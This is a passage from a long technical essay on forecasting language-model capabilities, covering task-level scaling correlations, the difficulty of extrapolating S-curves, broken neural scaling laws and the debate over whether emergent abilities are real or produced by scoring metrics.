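The correlation is zero when V equals E, but it is close to zero even when they are only roughly equal, staying between −0.2 and 0.2 as long as V is between half of E and 1.75 times E. One commenter pointed out that a zero correlation in noisy data is therefore a sign of some real persistence, because without persistence the correlation would be negative. Vance thought persistence and noise were unlikely to cancel in every comparison.

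But they need not cancel if the smaller models are at chance level. The earlier gain is then just noise, while the later gain also includes real improvement that differs from task to task. On four-option tests of 100 questions each, for example, a guessing model's score has a typical error of 4.3 points. If the large model's real gains have a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation is about −0.19 and R² is about 0.04. The noise makes the correlation negative, but the variation in real gains keeps it weak.

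This fits the MMLU results well. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average. A commenter who tried to predict the largest Chinchilla's score in each subject from the scores of all three smaller models could explain only 8% of the variation, and blamed the same problem. Vance answered that the 400-million and 7-billion-parameter Gopher models differed by far more than chance would explain (p = 6 × 10^−7). That is evidence that their overall performance differed, but it doesn't show that the gains on particular tasks were large enough to distinguish from noise.

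Among the smallest Gopher models, a reader named Tamay found a negative correlation between a task's gains up to about 1 billion parameters and its gains from there to 7 billion. Vance suggested that scale may not yet help at these sizes, so each model's scores are effectively a new random draw. A task that scored unusually well at one size would then tend to score worse at the next.

### Logits and the choice of models

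Vance also checked whether measuring gains in percentage points had hidden a correlation. Moving from 50% to 55% is a much smaller change in logits than moving from 94% to 99%, and scores are often near the bottom or top of the scale. She repeated the Gopher analysis with logits and still found no correlation. For MMLU, she first subtracted 14 points, the lowest score of any model in any subject, to reduce the effect of the floor. Few scores were above 90%, so she did not think the ceiling mattered much.

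One commenter thought the PaLM scores were positively correlated, especially in logits. Another rescaled the older language tasks to run from 13% to 95% before taking logits and got more predictive power, though it was "still confusingly low". For the 13 tasks above, using logits raises the correlation from −0.06 to 0.14. The choice of scale therefore affects the correlation, but the latest gain is not a good predictor of the next one under any of these changes.

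Another complaint was that comparing dozens of tasks on a single pair of models amounts to one observation, since any quirk of one training run affects all the tasks together. The models were also too far apart in size to show the shape of the curves. Vance had tried other small models, averages of several small models, and samples without the extreme values, and the correlation was always near zero. These checks make a fluke in one small model less likely, but they add no models between the existing sizes.

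### How smooth curves produce the same result

The low correlation could arise without noise. Suppose three tasks follow perfect logistic curves from 0% to 100%, each with a steepness of 4 per order of magnitude. They differ only in their midpoints, which are 10^10, 10^11 and 10^12 parameters. The table gives their scores in percent at the three PaLM sizes.

| Midpoint | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | Earlier gain | Later gain |
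|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 40.4 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 56 | 4 |
| 10^11 | 1.2 | 30.4 | 94.9 | 29 | 65 |
| 10^12 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 25.5 | 1 | 25 |
| Average | 13.9 | 42.4 | 73.5 | 28 | 31 |

The task with the largest earlier gain has almost no room left to improve. The task that had barely improved gains 25 points, and the task with the middle earlier gain improves by more than twice as much as before. The correlation between the two columns of gains is about −0.3, even though every score can be predicted exactly from its curve.

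The average rises almost linearly, by 32 points per order of magnitude at the earlier step and 33 at the later one, because the midpoints are evenly spread along the axis and one task begins to rise as another levels off. A smooth BIG-bench average is therefore compatible with uneven single tasks. Among real tasks, SingleOp resembles the curve with the earliest midpoint and MultiArith the one with the latest, even though both belong to the same collection of word problems.

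One commenter reached a similar conclusion by sorting performance on tasks into three phases: near chance, rising, and levelled off. With three models, a task can pass through these phases in ten ways. Only four of the ten tend to produce a positive correlation, and in all four the middle model is in the rising phase. If performance on most tasks completes its rise within a 100-fold increase in model size, models as far apart in size as Gopher's will seldom show gains on the same task at both steps.

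Smooth curves do not fully explain the results, though. In logits, all three tasks in the example gain 3.6 at the earlier step and 3.8 at the later one, which leaves no variation to correlate. If the curves differed in steepness, the steeper tasks would gain more at both steps and the correlation would be positive. For this reason, another commenter who had set out to explain the results without noise lost confidence in that approach. Explaining the zero correlation for Gopher in logits probably also requires noise or chance-level scores. The curves explain more of the result for PaLM, whose smallest model was already above chance on many tasks.

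### When the direction changes, or the jump moves

On some tasks, the last change in PaLM's accuracy did not predict even the direction of the next one. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM on eleven tasks that had won prizes in a contest for finding tasks that larger models do worse on. Accuracy fell on five of them between 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, but rose again on four of those five at 540 billion, in one case by less than a point.

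The clearest reversal came on a task about rounding to a given number of significant figures, where PaLM scored 37.8%, 26.8% and 59.9%, from the smallest model to the largest. One possible explanation, offered without a test, is that the middle model had learned an easier but wrong method, counting decimal places, and the largest had learned to ignore it. Recovery was often partial, and *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that on three of the tasks where scores had begun to rise again, larger PaLM models still scored below small ones. Because the contest selected tasks on which larger models did worse, these results don't show how common such reversals are.

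The model size at which scores on a task jump also depends on the prompt. In chain-of-thought prompting, the worked examples spell out the reasoning before each answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that with this method the same three models scored 15.8%, 73.7% and 94.7% on MultiArith, from smallest to largest. The bigger gain came at the first increase in size (58 points, then 21), whereas with ordinary prompts on the same questions it came at the second (3 points, then 35).

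Training also affects the model size at which scores rise. Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, briefly continued PaLM's training with exercises that included filling in missing stretches of text. They tested it on 21 BIG-bench tasks, and on most of these PaLM's scores had stayed roughly flat up to 62 billion parameters. On several tasks, such as checking a claim against evidence, the sharp rise now began at 62 billion parameters instead of 540 billion. On two others, the retrained 8-billion-parameter model beat the original 540-billion one. In one of those two, the model has to name the shape produced by a list of drawing commands. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) notes that whenever that task has three line commands, the answer is "triangle". A model that learns such a rule could gain many points without getting better at geometry.

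A jump at 540 billion parameters therefore depends on the particular series of models and how they were tested. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not.

### Forecasts that use more than the last gain

Vance's result is strong evidence against forecasting that scores on a task will keep improving at their latest rate. It provides little evidence for or against methods that use the level of the score, results on related tasks or results from other models. In the three-task example, anyone who knew the steepness could calculate the largest model's score from the middle model's score alone.

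In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) tried a method that uses more information. They collected 56,143 BIG-bench results from 51 models in six families, including PaLM, GPT-3 and Gopher. They then trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model family, parameter count, task and number of worked examples in the prompt. On randomly withheld results, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.95 and a typical error of less than 5 points on a 100-point scale.

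That R² is not directly comparable with the 0.04 for PaLM because the network predicted scores rather than gains, and a predictor can explain much of the variation in scores just by learning which tasks are easy. Random withholding also made the problem easier, since a model's score with two worked examples is not hard to guess if its scores with one and three are in the training data. R² fell to 0.86 when whole combinations of model families and tasks were withheld.

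In the random test, tasks with jumps were only slightly harder to predict than others, with an R² of 0.94 against 0.95. A modified form of arithmetic on which models improve abruptly was one of the most predictable tasks. Ye and colleagues think the network had learned about the jump from results for other models or prompts. When they withheld more results, the network often overestimated scores and predicted some jumps that did not happen. Larger models were also harder to predict than smaller ones. In nearly all of these tests, the network filled gaps between known results, and Ye and colleagues offered only preliminary findings on models larger than any in the training data.

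## Why is an S-curve hard to extend from its early part?

The three logistic curves that helped explain PaLM's gains are easy to extend because they all level off at 100%. On a real benchmark, the forecaster may have to estimate the ceiling, and low scores contain almost no information about it.

### Two curves with the same early scores

Suppose the floor is zero and call the ceiling A. The logistic function can then take this form:

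score = A · e^(k(x − m)) · (1 − score/A)

Far below the midpoint, the score is a small fraction of A, so the last factor is close to 1 and the curve is nearly an exponential. Taking logarithms gives

ln(score) ≈ kx + (ln A − km)

Early data therefore determine the steepness k and the number in the brackets, but not A and m separately. Halving the ceiling A leaves that number unchanged if the midpoint m also falls by ln 2 / k. With a steepness of 2 per order of magnitude, the midpoint falls by about 0.35 orders of magnitude.

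The table compares two S-curves. One has a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint of 10^12 parameters, and the other has a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint of 10^11.65 parameters. The second column gives the exponential that both follow at the start.

| Parameters | Exponential | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 10^10 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 10^11 | 13.5% | 11.9% | 10.7% |
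| 10^12 | 100% | 50.0% | 33.4% |
| 10^13 | 739% | 88.1% | 46.9% |

At 10^11 parameters, the two curves differ by 1.2 percentage points. A score of about 11% on a 100-question test has a standard error of 3 points, so the test cannot distinguish between them. Reducing the standard error to 0.6 points, half the gap between the curves, would take about 2,700 questions. Yet at 10^13 parameters, one curve predicts accuracy of nearly 90% and the other predicts accuracy below 50%.

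*why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, a short mathematical post, describes the task as detecting a change in growth rate. A logistic curve grows like an exponential whose rate shrinks as the score nears the ceiling. Between 10^10 and 10^11 parameters, the rate falls from 98% to 88% of its initial value on the first curve and from 96% to 79% on the second. A forecaster can infer the ceiling from the data only by detecting the difference between these two slowdowns.

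The example also understates the difficulty, because it treats the steepness as known. If the forecaster has to estimate the steepness too, a curve with a ceiling of 50%, a steepness of 2.13 and a midpoint of 10^11.55 fits equally well, because it passes exactly through the first curve's scores at 10^10 and 10^11. Testing only the models at those two points could not distinguish the curves, however many questions were used. A third model halfway between those two models would score 4.7% on one curve and 4.9% on the other, and telling those scores apart would take about 100,000 questions.

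### Floors, few models and uneven shapes

A chance floor makes the curve harder to extend. On a four-option test, guessing scores 25%, so the whole curve must fit in the remaining 75 points. The gap between the two curves at 10^11 parameters shrinks to 0.9 points, while the standard error on 100 questions grows to nearly 5, so a forecaster needs four times as many questions as before to tell the curves apart. At 10^10 parameters the model scores about 26%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Even on tests without a chance floor, a small model's score can hide some ability. A model with a true accuracy of 1.8% has a 16% chance of getting all 100 questions wrong. One remedy, used in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), is to give small models hints until their scores rise above the floor.

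Developers also train each model in only a few sizes. Even with a known floor, a logistic curve has three unknown constants, so it can usually pass through all three PaLM scores on a task, leaving no other score to test it against.

The logistic function is also symmetric. If a score takes one order of magnitude to climb from 10% to 50% of the ceiling, the curve implies that it will take one more to reach 90%. Benchmark scores may not follow this pattern, but fitting a more flexible curve can increase the error. *Logistic vegetation trajectories and their implications for land surface phenology* (2026), a study of seasonal plant growth, tested this on simulated data. When the true curve was asymmetric, an ordinary logistic put the date of 10% growth about 15 days off on average. Adding a shape constant cut this bias to 5 days but raised the typical total error from 16 days to 22, because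 the estimates became much more variable. When the true curve was symmetric, the extra constant doubled the error at the 10% date and hardly changed it at the midpoint. Flexibility thus adds the most error near the ends of the curve, including the upper end that capability forecasts try to predict.

Many benchmarks also mix skills that models acquire at different sizes. Suppose half the questions need a skill with a midpoint of 10^10 parameters and the other half need one with a midpoint of 10^13, both with a steepness of 3. The benchmark score is 2% at 10^9 parameters, 25% at 10^10, 48% at 10^11 and 52% at 10^12. Through 10^12, the data look like a sigmoid with a ceiling near 50%, and the forecaster has points on both sides of its midpoint. But the score then rises to 75% at 10^13 and 98% at 10^14, a second rise that no fitting program could have found in the earlier scores.

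### What forecasters in other fields found

People who forecast sales, populations and epidemics have fitted S-curves for decades, usually against time. Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker ran a simulation study that *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, describes as 35,000 fits to artificial data with random noise. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives a typical result: if the data cover about half the curve and each point is uncertain by 10% of its value, the estimated ceiling is uncertain by 20%, at 95% confidence.

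Benchmark scores are much noisier than this in the early part of the curve. On a 100-question test, the standard error falls to 10% of the score only when the score reaches 50%. At a score of 11%, the standard error is 28% of the score, and at 1.8% it is 74%.

Modis also warns that fitted curves tend to flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this bias worse. To compensate, he fits the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeps the highest plausible ceiling. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low after ten years. He replied to critics that this was within the expected error, which is true but also shows how wide that error is.

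Studies of epidemics suggest that an S-curve is hard to extend from its early part because its turning point, where growth stops accelerating, is hard to predict. Castro and Ares (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model to the spread of COVID-19 in Spain and found that a slowdown in new infections did not show when the peak would come. Forecasts were reliable for a short period, after which the possible paths diverged very quickly. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika outbreaks in Brazil, found that estimates of the final number of cases stabilized once the data extended slightly past the turning point. The estimates also improved when the forecasters set the turning point using outside knowledge, such as the season when mosquitoes become scarce.

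The same pattern appears with artificial data. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, a programming exercise, a standard fitting routine failed to converge when the points stopped at the midpoint. When they extended two units beyond it, the parameter of interest came out between 0.83 and 1.70, and with three units, between 0.90 and 1.18. Enough early data can still, in principle, determine the ceiling. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), early and middle observations of logistic population growth did identify the ceiling, but with an extremely wide confidence region.

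In his 2020 forecast, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden wrote that noisy data rarely show where an S-curve will turn unless many points lie beyond the turn, and he had few such points. He fixed the curve's ceiling in advance, which makes the fit stable but moves the uncertainty into the choice of ceiling. People who argue over when AI progress as a whole will level off face the same difficulty.

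### Broken neural scaling laws

One response is to replace the sigmoid with a more general curve. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a chain of power laws joined by smooth bends, which they call breaks. With one break, the formula is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is usually an error rate or a loss, x is the quantity being scaled, and a is the limit that y approaches. Well below the break at d, the bracket is close to 1 and y − a falls as a power law with exponent c₀. Well above the break, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the change is, and small values give a sharp corner. Each further break adds another bracketed factor with its own three constants.

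When c₀ is zero and c₁f is 1, the broken law reduces to the logistic curve y = a + b/(1 + (x/d)^(1/f)). This describes an error rate that starts at a + b, is halfway to a at x = d, and levels off at a. The broken law can also describe lopsided curves, several plateaus, and scores that get worse before they get better.

A curve with enough breaks can fit almost anything, so Caballero and colleagues took an existing collection of results, fitted their curve to the runs with less training data, and tested it on the runs with the most. It was the most accurate of five formulas on 69% of 72 image-classification tasks and 75% of 20 language tasks, including seven of the ten from BIG-bench.

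This is good evidence against plain power laws, which made up three of the four rivals, but less direct evidence against sigmoids. The fourth rival includes the logistic as a special case but has an extra constant for asymmetry. It was the best on 14% of the image tasks and none of the language tasks. A plain logistic might have done better or worse, because a formula with fewer constants is less flexible but also less sensitive to noise. In addition, most of the fits already included data from around a break.

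Caballero and colleagues trained small networks to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 training examples and averaging over more than a thousand runs at each size. Accuracy began to improve much faster at around 415 examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720. When they simulated the curve without noise, they still needed points up to about 415 examples. They concluded that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

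The broken law also needs more data than most model series provide. With one break, it has six constants to fit, and the GPT-3 series has only eight models. Caballero and colleagues show that seven models were enough to predict the eighth model's score on some GPT-3 tasks, but say that on many others the scores varied too much between training runs.

Finnveden had a similar worry when a commenter urged him to use the broken law on his graphs. He took the advice to mean, roughly, extending the latest straight segment, and thought his points were too noisy to fit a line through just the last few. He suggested fitting a power law to all the points above about 50% instead. This effectively assumes that how fast models leave chance level doesn't help predict how fast they approach the top, which he found plausible. The fit also can't be made until models are past the midpoint.

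Fitting the broken law also gives a single curve with no measure of its uncertainty. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to address this in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* by training a neural network on large numbers of artificial scaling curves, many with breaks, to return a range of likely continuations. But when the artificial error rates only fell, they always cut off the visible data after the last break, because they considered unexpected future breaks "inherently too difficult to predict". The network's ranges therefore don't account for such breaks, which a forecaster of new capabilities would most like to know about.

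### When to trust a sigmoid forecast

A sigmoid forecast is much more reliable when some models are past the midpoint, the ceiling is known and the extension is short. For the curve with a ceiling of 100%, suppose a forecaster knows the ceiling, tests two models on 100 questions each and draws a straight line through the logits of their scores. The standard error of each logit is about 1/√(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of questions and p is the score, so it falls from 0.75 at a score of 1.8% to 0.31 at 12% and 0.20 at 50%.

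The forecast for 10^13 parameters from models of 10^10 and 10^11 parameters is 88%, but one standard error either way runs from 56% to 98%. The same range for a forecast from models of 10^11 and 10^12 parameters is 82% to 92%. The second forecast is more precise because its scores are nearer the middle of the curve, where logits are most precise, and because it extends the line half as far.

The most convincing success in extending an S-curve comes from reinforcement learning, a stage of post-training in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted a sigmoid to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one training run on mathematics problems, leaving out the first 1,500. They then continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the scores stayed close to the curve. The sigmoid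 gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and repeated smaller runs suggested a margin of about 2 points. A power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 100%.

The conditions for this extrapolation were unusually favorable. The fit used about 75 measurements from a single run, each based on 16 attempts at 1,000 problems, and the curve had already begun to flatten. The extrapolation covered a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude, whereas the two largest GPT-3 models are 1.1 orders of magnitude apart.

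Even when a forecast extends to only twice the compute, it is not always clear beforehand which curve to use. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both a sigmoid and a straight line in log compute to two reinforcement-learning runs. The two curves were often almost identical over the fitted range. When the runs continued to nearly twice the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the line, while the one trained on mathematics and code flattened as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts were more accurate for mathematics than for coding and planning, and more accurate for averages than for single benchmarks.

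When a run is too short to show any flattening, a forecaster can decline to estimate the ceiling. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for models trained to solve chess puzzles in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They judged that they could not reliably estimate a ceiling from their runs, so they fitted a straight line in log compute and treated it as a local approximation.

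## Are the jumps real, or made by the scoring?

Unforeseen breaks in a curve limit capability forecasts, but how much depends on whether abilities really improve so abruptly. Researchers have disagreed about that since 2022, and much of the argument is about how testers turn a model's answers into a score.

### The definition and two cases

An emergent ability is one that small models lack and larger models have. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. They also said that better training data, among other things, can lower the model size at which an ability appears.

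One of their cases is three-digit arithmetic. They said the ability first appeared in the GPT-3 series with the 13-billion-parameter model, which took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train. That model was the first to score clearly above zero on three-digit addition, at 8.4%. On a similar set of problems from BIG-bench, Google's LaMDA models stayed near zero until they reached 68 billion parameters and 10^23 FLOP.

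Another case is Word in Context (WiC), the test of word senses. GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored at chance on it, and only the largest PaLM model clearly did better. That model took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, over four times as much as Chinchilla. GPT-3 had scored slightly above chance when given more examples in the prompt, but that lead disappeared on the official test questions.

Under this definition, the change is both sharp and unpredictable. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo disputed both claims in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that a model's errors decline smoothly as it grows, and that the researcher's choice of metric makes this smooth improvement look like a jump.

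### How exact-match scoring bends a smooth curve

Their argument starts from a scaling law. Suppose the loss on each token of an answer falls as a power law in the parameter count N, so that loss = (c/N)^a for some positive constants c and a. Loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct token, so

p = e^(−(c/N)^a)

Now suppose that the answer has L tokens and that the tester gives a point only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a point is

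accuracy ≈ p^L = e^(−L(c/N)^a)

The three researchers acknowledge that the independence assumption is not strictly true, but they found that the formula reproduces the shape of the published jumps. The table shows the formula's results for a five-token answer as p rises in equal steps.

| Chance that one token is right | Expected wrong tokens out of five | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
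| 0.50 | 2.50 | 3% |
| 0.65 | 1.75 | 12% |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 77% |

The expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls by 0.75 at every step, while accuracy rises by 8 points, then 21, then 45. A small test set exaggerates the apparent jump in accuracy. At p = 0.3, the model gets 0.24% of five-token answers right, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about 78% of the time.

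On a logarithmic axis, though, the formula explains a long flat start better than a steep rise. Making the answer longer moves the curve to the right, by a factor of L^(1/a) in parameters, but doesn't change its shape, because the steepness depends only on a. For the formula to reproduce GPT-3's last step in three-digit addition, from 8.4% to 80.4%, the loss per token on those sums must have fallen about 11-fold. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, the loss on ordinary text falls by only 18% over the same step. The errors on addition may still have declined smoothly, which is enough for the argument, but nobody could have predicted how fast from the general law for loss.

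Multiple-choice tests involve a cutoff instead of a product. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the simplest version, in which a hidden score z = a log s + b rises steadily with scale s, and the model passes a question when z exceeds a threshold τ. The mark for that question then flips from 0 to 1 at a single scale. But a benchmark averages many questions, so its score jumps only if the model crosses many of their thresholds at about the same scale. Otherwise, the average rises gradually even though each question is marked right or wrong.

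### Three tests of the metric explanation

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first tested GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one, and the improvement looked smooth. When they generated more test questions, they found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^L implies.

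This is good evidence that small models were making progress that exact matching had missed. The evidence for a smooth curve is weaker, because OpenAI offered outside users only four of the models at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, and the curve could easily bend between them.

The GPT-3 paper's scores for eight model sizes allow a rough check. If a three-digit sum is treated as three independent digits, the cube root of the accuracy gives the chance of getting one digit right. That chance rises from 11% at 125 million parameters to 21% at 6.7 billion, then to 44% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion. Extending a line from the 125-million model through the 6.7-billion model would have predicted about 28% for the largest. The estimate is rough because some sums have four digits and GPT-3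 often processes several digits as one token. Still, the curve bends clearly even after the effect of exact matching is removed.

They next looked at BIG-bench as a whole, where at most five of the 39 preferred metrics ever showed a possible jump. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% used one of two metrics. Exact String Match gives a point only for a perfect answer, and Multiple Choice Grade gives one only if the right option has the highest probability. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench results used those two metrics. If most did, most of the jumps would appear under them even if the metrics didn't cause the jumps.

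Rescoring the same outputs is a more direct test. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored LaMDA's public outputs using the Brier score instead of Multiple Choice Grade, and the jumps it examined disappeared. The Brier score adds up, over all the options, the squared difference between the probability the model gives an option and the correct value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others).

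Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. One was a small network trained to compress and rebuild photographs. When the metric had a sharp enough cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in larger versions of the network. This shows that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created the jumps reported in language models.

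Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the argument. On six BIG-bench tasks with jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in models whose scores were still flat. They accepted that exact matching can disguise gradual progress as emergence. But they noted that the improving loss could not be used to predict the scale at which the score would rise, and that jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't have long answers that a model could get partly right.

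### The logarithmic axis

The horizontal axis can also make gradual gains look abrupt. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, discussed this with a critic in the comments on his and Edelman's essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over …*. The critic argued that smooth progress in loss does not guarantee smooth progress on tasks. One of his examples was Barak's research on networks learning parity (whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones), where accuracy rises sharply even though some internal measures change gradually.

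Barak agreed that sudden improvements sometimes happen, but he pointed out that such graphs usually show the logarithm of the parameter count, so the improvement takes a large increase in parameters. The critic conceded that the logarithmic axis makes many of these transitions look more abrupt than they are. He said that the original paper on grokking definitely has this problem. Grokking is a sudden rise from chance to near-perfect accuracy on unseen problems, long after a network has learned its training examples.

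Mind Matters' *A Graph Can Tell a Story* (2023) illustrates the effect with an accuracy of 25 + 0.3X, where X is the number of parameters. If X is in billions, the eight GPT-3 sizes would score 25.0%, 25.1%, 25.2%, 25.4%, 25.8%, 27.0%, 28.9% and 77.5%. On a logarithmic axis, these scores look like a clear case of emergence, although each extra billion parameters adds the same 0.3 points.

GPT-3's real scores on three-digit addition are close to this pattern. On a linear axis, a straight line from zero to GPT-3's score passes within 2.5 points of the scores of all seven smaller models. Accuracy rose by 0.64 points per extra billion parameters between the smallest model and the 13-billion one, and by 0.44 points between 13 billion and 175 billion, so progress per added parameter did not speed up.

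Plotting model size on an ordinary axis instead of a logarithmic one does little to improve forecasts. Developers increase scale by multiplying it, and a developer who goes from 13 billion parameters to 175 billion gains 72 points whichever axis is used. The six smallest models all score below 1%, and a line fitted to their scores on the ordinary axis predicts about 20% for GPT-3, far below its actual score.

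Some changes are visible without a logarithmic axis. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model of 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one character at a time. Plotted against training steps on a linear axis, the model's vocabulary changed abruptly when it went from producing fragments to whole words, while its loss curve showed nothing unusual. This is one very small model, and the change came during training rather than between model sizes.

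### Thresholds in loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides stronger evidence that the jumps are not just an effect of the scoring. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then plotted their scores on 12 benchmarks against loss instead of size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly. This supports the assumption behind Finnveden's graphs.

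Scores on eight of the benchmarks improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, the models scored no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics. The probability given to the right option also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score did improve before that point, but they argued that this improvement did not reflect an ability to answer the questions. On a four-option question, a model that gives each option a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. One that always gives option A a probability of 1 is right a quarter of the time and averages 1.5. A model can therefore improve its Brier score from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming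 less confident, without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

They made the same objection to the LaMDA result. By their reading, only the largest LaMDA model beat the Brier score for guessing on the four tasks, so most of the points on the smooth curve came from models that could not do the tasks. This reading depends on their guess about how Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had scaled the Brier scores. But on any smooth metric, a model whose score improves while remaining worse than guessing may not be getting better at the task.

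Du and colleagues found that scores began to rise once the loss fell below 2.2, but the rise was gradual rather than a sudden jump. A forecaster who knows this threshold can use a scaling law to work out which future model will cross it. But Du and colleagues located the threshold using models that had already crossed it, and the 28 smaller models they trained from scratch all stayed near chance on the four benchmarks. The threshold of 2.2 is also specific to their text and tokenizer, so another developer can't reuse it.

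### Why multiple choice stays hard to predict

In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score, which they had proposed a year earlier as a remedy for jumps, does not make multiple-choice results predictable. They tracked individual questions from 12 benchmarks across five model families. As on ARC Challenge, comparing the right answer with the wrong options weakened the relation between scores and compute, and using the Brier score instead of accuracy did not restore it.

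Suppose a model gives the right option on a four-option question a probability of 0.4. It gets the point if the other 0.6 is split evenly among the wrong options, at 0.2 each, but not if one wrong option has all of it. A larger model can even lose a point that a smaller one got, despite giving the right answer more probability. This happens if the right answer's probability doubles from 0.02 to 0.04 while one wrong answer's rises from 0.01 to 0.05.

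Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually both rise with compute. But for any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over questions does not cancel this variation, because shifting probability between wrong options affects accuracy only when one of them is close to overtaking the right one. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of every option on every question, and Schaeffer and colleagues left open whether anyone can do that accurately.

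An average score can also stay flat while performance improves on some questions and worsens on others. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) grouped questions by difficulty on tasks with jumps. As models grew, performance on hard questions got worse before it got better, while performance on easy ones got better, then worse, then better again. At first the two trends cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply when performance on the easy questions began to recover. The jump on such tasks is real, but grouping the questions reveals changes that come before it.

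### Tasks that need a minimum depth

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, processes text in a stack of layers. Wei and colleagues suggested that a task with many sequential steps might need many layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) proved a result of this kind for a retrieval task. Given "a = 3. b = a. c = b.", for example, the model has to find the value of c by following the chain back to 3.

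The proof simplifies by assuming that a position in the text can draw on another only if the two already share some information, and that it then receives everything the other contains. The length of chain that a position has information about can then at most triple with each layer. A chain of D steps therefore needs at least log₃(2D) layers, or at least three for five steps and five for 50.

Muşat calls this a very strong argument against the metric explanation, because no choice of metric would let a network with too few layers solve the task. Within its assumptions, the argument shows that a jump can be real. It explains the jumps in large models much less well, because the bound grows so slowly that a model with 12 layers would meet it for chains of over 250,000 steps. Muşat expects the true requirement to be higher, and in his experiments longer chains did need more layers. But training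 mattered at least as much. When he rewarded small transformers only for the final answer, they failed at chains of three steps whether they had one layer or eight. They learned when he also rewarded the intermediate steps.

### Lucky and unlucky training runs

Scaling plots almost always show one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition with 200 random seeds at each size. A seed sets the network's random starting values and the order of its training examples. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on adding 40-digit numbers.

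At many sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs and their average accuracy both rose fairly gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from the low cluster to the high one. With one run per size, some seeds gave a sudden jump and others nearly a straight line, even though the training recipe was the same.

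Suppose successful training runs score 90%, failed runs score 5%, and the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score over many runs rises from 22% to 39%, 56% and 73%, but a single run will most likely score 5% at the two smaller sizes and 90% at the two larger ones. Every run scores at least 17 points above or below the average, so someone who predicted the average correctly still would not know what the next model will score.

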